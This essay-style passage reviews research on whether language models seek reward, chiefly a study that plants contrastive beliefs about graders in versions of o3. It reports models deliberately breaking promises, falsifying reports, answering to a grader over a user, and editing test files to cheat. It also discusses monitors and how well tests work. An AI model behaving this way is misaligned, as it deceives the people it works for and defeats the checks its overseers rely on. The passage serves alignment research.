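Evolution could hardly have made early humans care directly about their genes. Nothing they saw or heard would have revealed that DNA exists, so, as Hubinger and colleagues note, evolution would have had to build the concept into the brain. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text about graders, rewards and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. They already have the concept of what training rewards, and training only needs to connect it to action. The comparison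 with evolution may therefore be too reassuring about the chance that models will aim directly at what training rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether this happens. The difficulty is the one that CoinRun illustrates. When a grader rewards what developers want, a model that tries to please the grader and a model that tries to do what developers want behave identically. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed:

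1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards one habit, such as writing loops in a compact form called a list comprehension, while another authority prefers ordinary loops.
2. A language model turned each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and textbooks.
3. They trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
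4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each one used comprehensions.

The measure is

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the habit − rate when the other authority prefers it.

The documents describe what each authority prefers and never how AI models behave, because a model could imitate any behaviour they described. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because capable models may suspect a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

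A change in behaviour after learning about one authority does not reveal whom a model is trying to please. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and it started writing comprehensions. Setting two authorities against each other also solved this problem.

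The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results for the four versions of o3 from successive stages of training. The researchers trained 36 separate copies of each version to cover three habits of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but weaker and less consistent on two of the other sets.

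The paper then turns from style to honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the work without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
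|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty, however, made the model honest most of the time. This would make sense if the late version already assumed that graders care about finished work. In a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

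The researchers also checked the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had also leaned that way, and the training to please users was the least successful of the three. The change between versions of o3 is therefore better evidence than the size of any single gap.

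All the evidence of growth comes from one training run, and most of it from short tasks. The documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers did not compare the models broadly before and after. Still, a side effect could produce this pattern only if it depended on which authority preferred what and grew with training.

### Whether pleasing the grader could be a simple rule

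A model can exploit a grader without representing it. For example, Højmark and colleagues note that a model might have learned to mark every difficult test as one to skip. This is a heuristic in the ordinary sense, and the model's beliefs about graders would not affect it.

A rule that narrow cannot explain the results for o3, whose behaviour changed with facts it had only just learned. Further evidence comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. This training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so at least gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

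Even a broad rule can be short, such as "find out what the grader rewards, and do that". Like the recognition heuristic, it can be this short because the agent already has the abilities the rule relies on. A language model can recognise signs of a grader, recall what it has read about graders and work out what would satisfy one. The rule also ignores information, because it disregards what users and developers want when the grader rewards something else.

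This kind of rule could explain one of the paper's transcripts. A user asks a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model answers 4. It may have weighed the chance that the block was genuine, or the mention of a grader may have been enough to trigger the answer. The researchers chose the transcript because it was striking, so it shows that a model can behave this way but not how often it does.

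Experiments can test whether a model follows its authorities in a fixed order. A model using take-the-best would follow the grader's preference whenever there was one and ignore the other authorities. With a weighted sum, the others could together outweigh the grader. The published experiments set only one authority against the grader at a time. If users, developers and the law all opposed the grader together and the model still sided with the grader just as often, that would suggest a fixed order. If the grader's advantage shrank with each added opponent, the model would be weighing the authorities against each other.

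Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking so that it covers a simple rule, a desire for reward itself, and a plan to please graders for the sake of something else. The three would look alike whenever a grader is watching, but should differ elsewhere:

| Situation | Simple rule | Reward as the final goal | Approval as a means to another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signs of a grader | Pleases the grader | Pleases the grader | Pleases the grader |
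| No signs of a grader | Falls back on other habits | Looks for some other source of reward | Pursues the other goal |
| A chance to alter the grade directly | Takes it only if it resembles what worked in training | Takes it | Takes it if this helps with the other goal |

If the simple rule is the correct explanation, a model can put satisfying its grader first without having any long-term ambition, and the results for o3 can be consistent with Turner's claim that agents will not primarily value reward. Training would have strengthened a routine for satisfying checks, much as it strengthens a robot's routine for finding rubbish. The model would not necessarily resist if developers changed the grader, and would do what the new grader rewards.

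However, the rule could still do harm, because it sets the model's aim and the model can use its full planning ability to pursue it. The late version of o3 broke its promises deliberately. In one transcript, it recalled what OpenAI's leadership wanted, considered how the grader would probably score the result, and made a promise it planned to break. When the grader is wrong, a simple rule combined with skilful planning produces the kind of failure that people expect from a wrong goal.

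Beyond these three possibilities, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward for the task at hand. Evidence that a model responds to its grader does not establish that it cares only about that reward.

### Testing behaviour and reading internals

If a system runs mainly on heuristics, the most useful tests are those in which its cues favour different answers, as when it compares 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres. Each failure then points to a particular rule, and developers can add training examples where that rule gives the wrong answer. But correcting one rule does little to ensure that the others are reliable, so the tests have to cover many different situations. Inside the network, researchers would look for the conditions that activate each rule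 and check whether those conditions predict mistakes on new problems.

With a system that searches, keeping the apparent goal fixed and putting obstacles in the way is more informative. If the system reaches the same outcome by a new route, that outcome is probably its goal. Researchers can also look for the plan itself, as they did in the Sokoban network, and for whatever makes one plan win over another. What makes a plan win matters more for safety but is harder to find, since a probe that detects where the agent is going does not show why it is going there. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training could select systems partly by their internal workings. This would address the problem that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is pursuing a red object or a door, but the methods for reading networks were far too limited for that at the time.

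Ordinary testing is less reliable for systems that respond to what they infer about graders, because a test is a situation with a grader. A model may be honest throughout a safety test because it has inferred that the test rewards honesty. More varied training would have helped the agent in CoinRun, because running past the coin would then have earned it less reward. It may not help with a model that correctly infers what each grader rewards, because that model earns full reward everywhere. Punishing bad behaviour could have the same limitation if it only teaches the model what graders check.

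Reading a model's written reasoning helps to some extent in identifying its goals. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of their transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. The two figures may not cover the same transcripts, but they suggest that the models took some of these actions without any written sign.

Internal measurements can fill part of the gap. The paper cites two reports from Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training attempts, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, researchers altered the internal representation of the grader during training, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The second result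 is stronger because it shows that the representation affected what the model did, but it does not show whether the model was following a simple rule or pursuing reward as a goal. To find out, researchers would have to make the same alteration in situations where the rule and the goal lead to different actions, such as those without a grader.

Testing a model by changing its beliefs works only if the model then acts on the new beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the models reliably used what they had learned, and a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs. If the method finds no gap in a new model, the model may not have the goal of pleasing its grader, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. To tell these apart, researchers could first train a copy of the model to please its grader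 and check that the method detects that goal.
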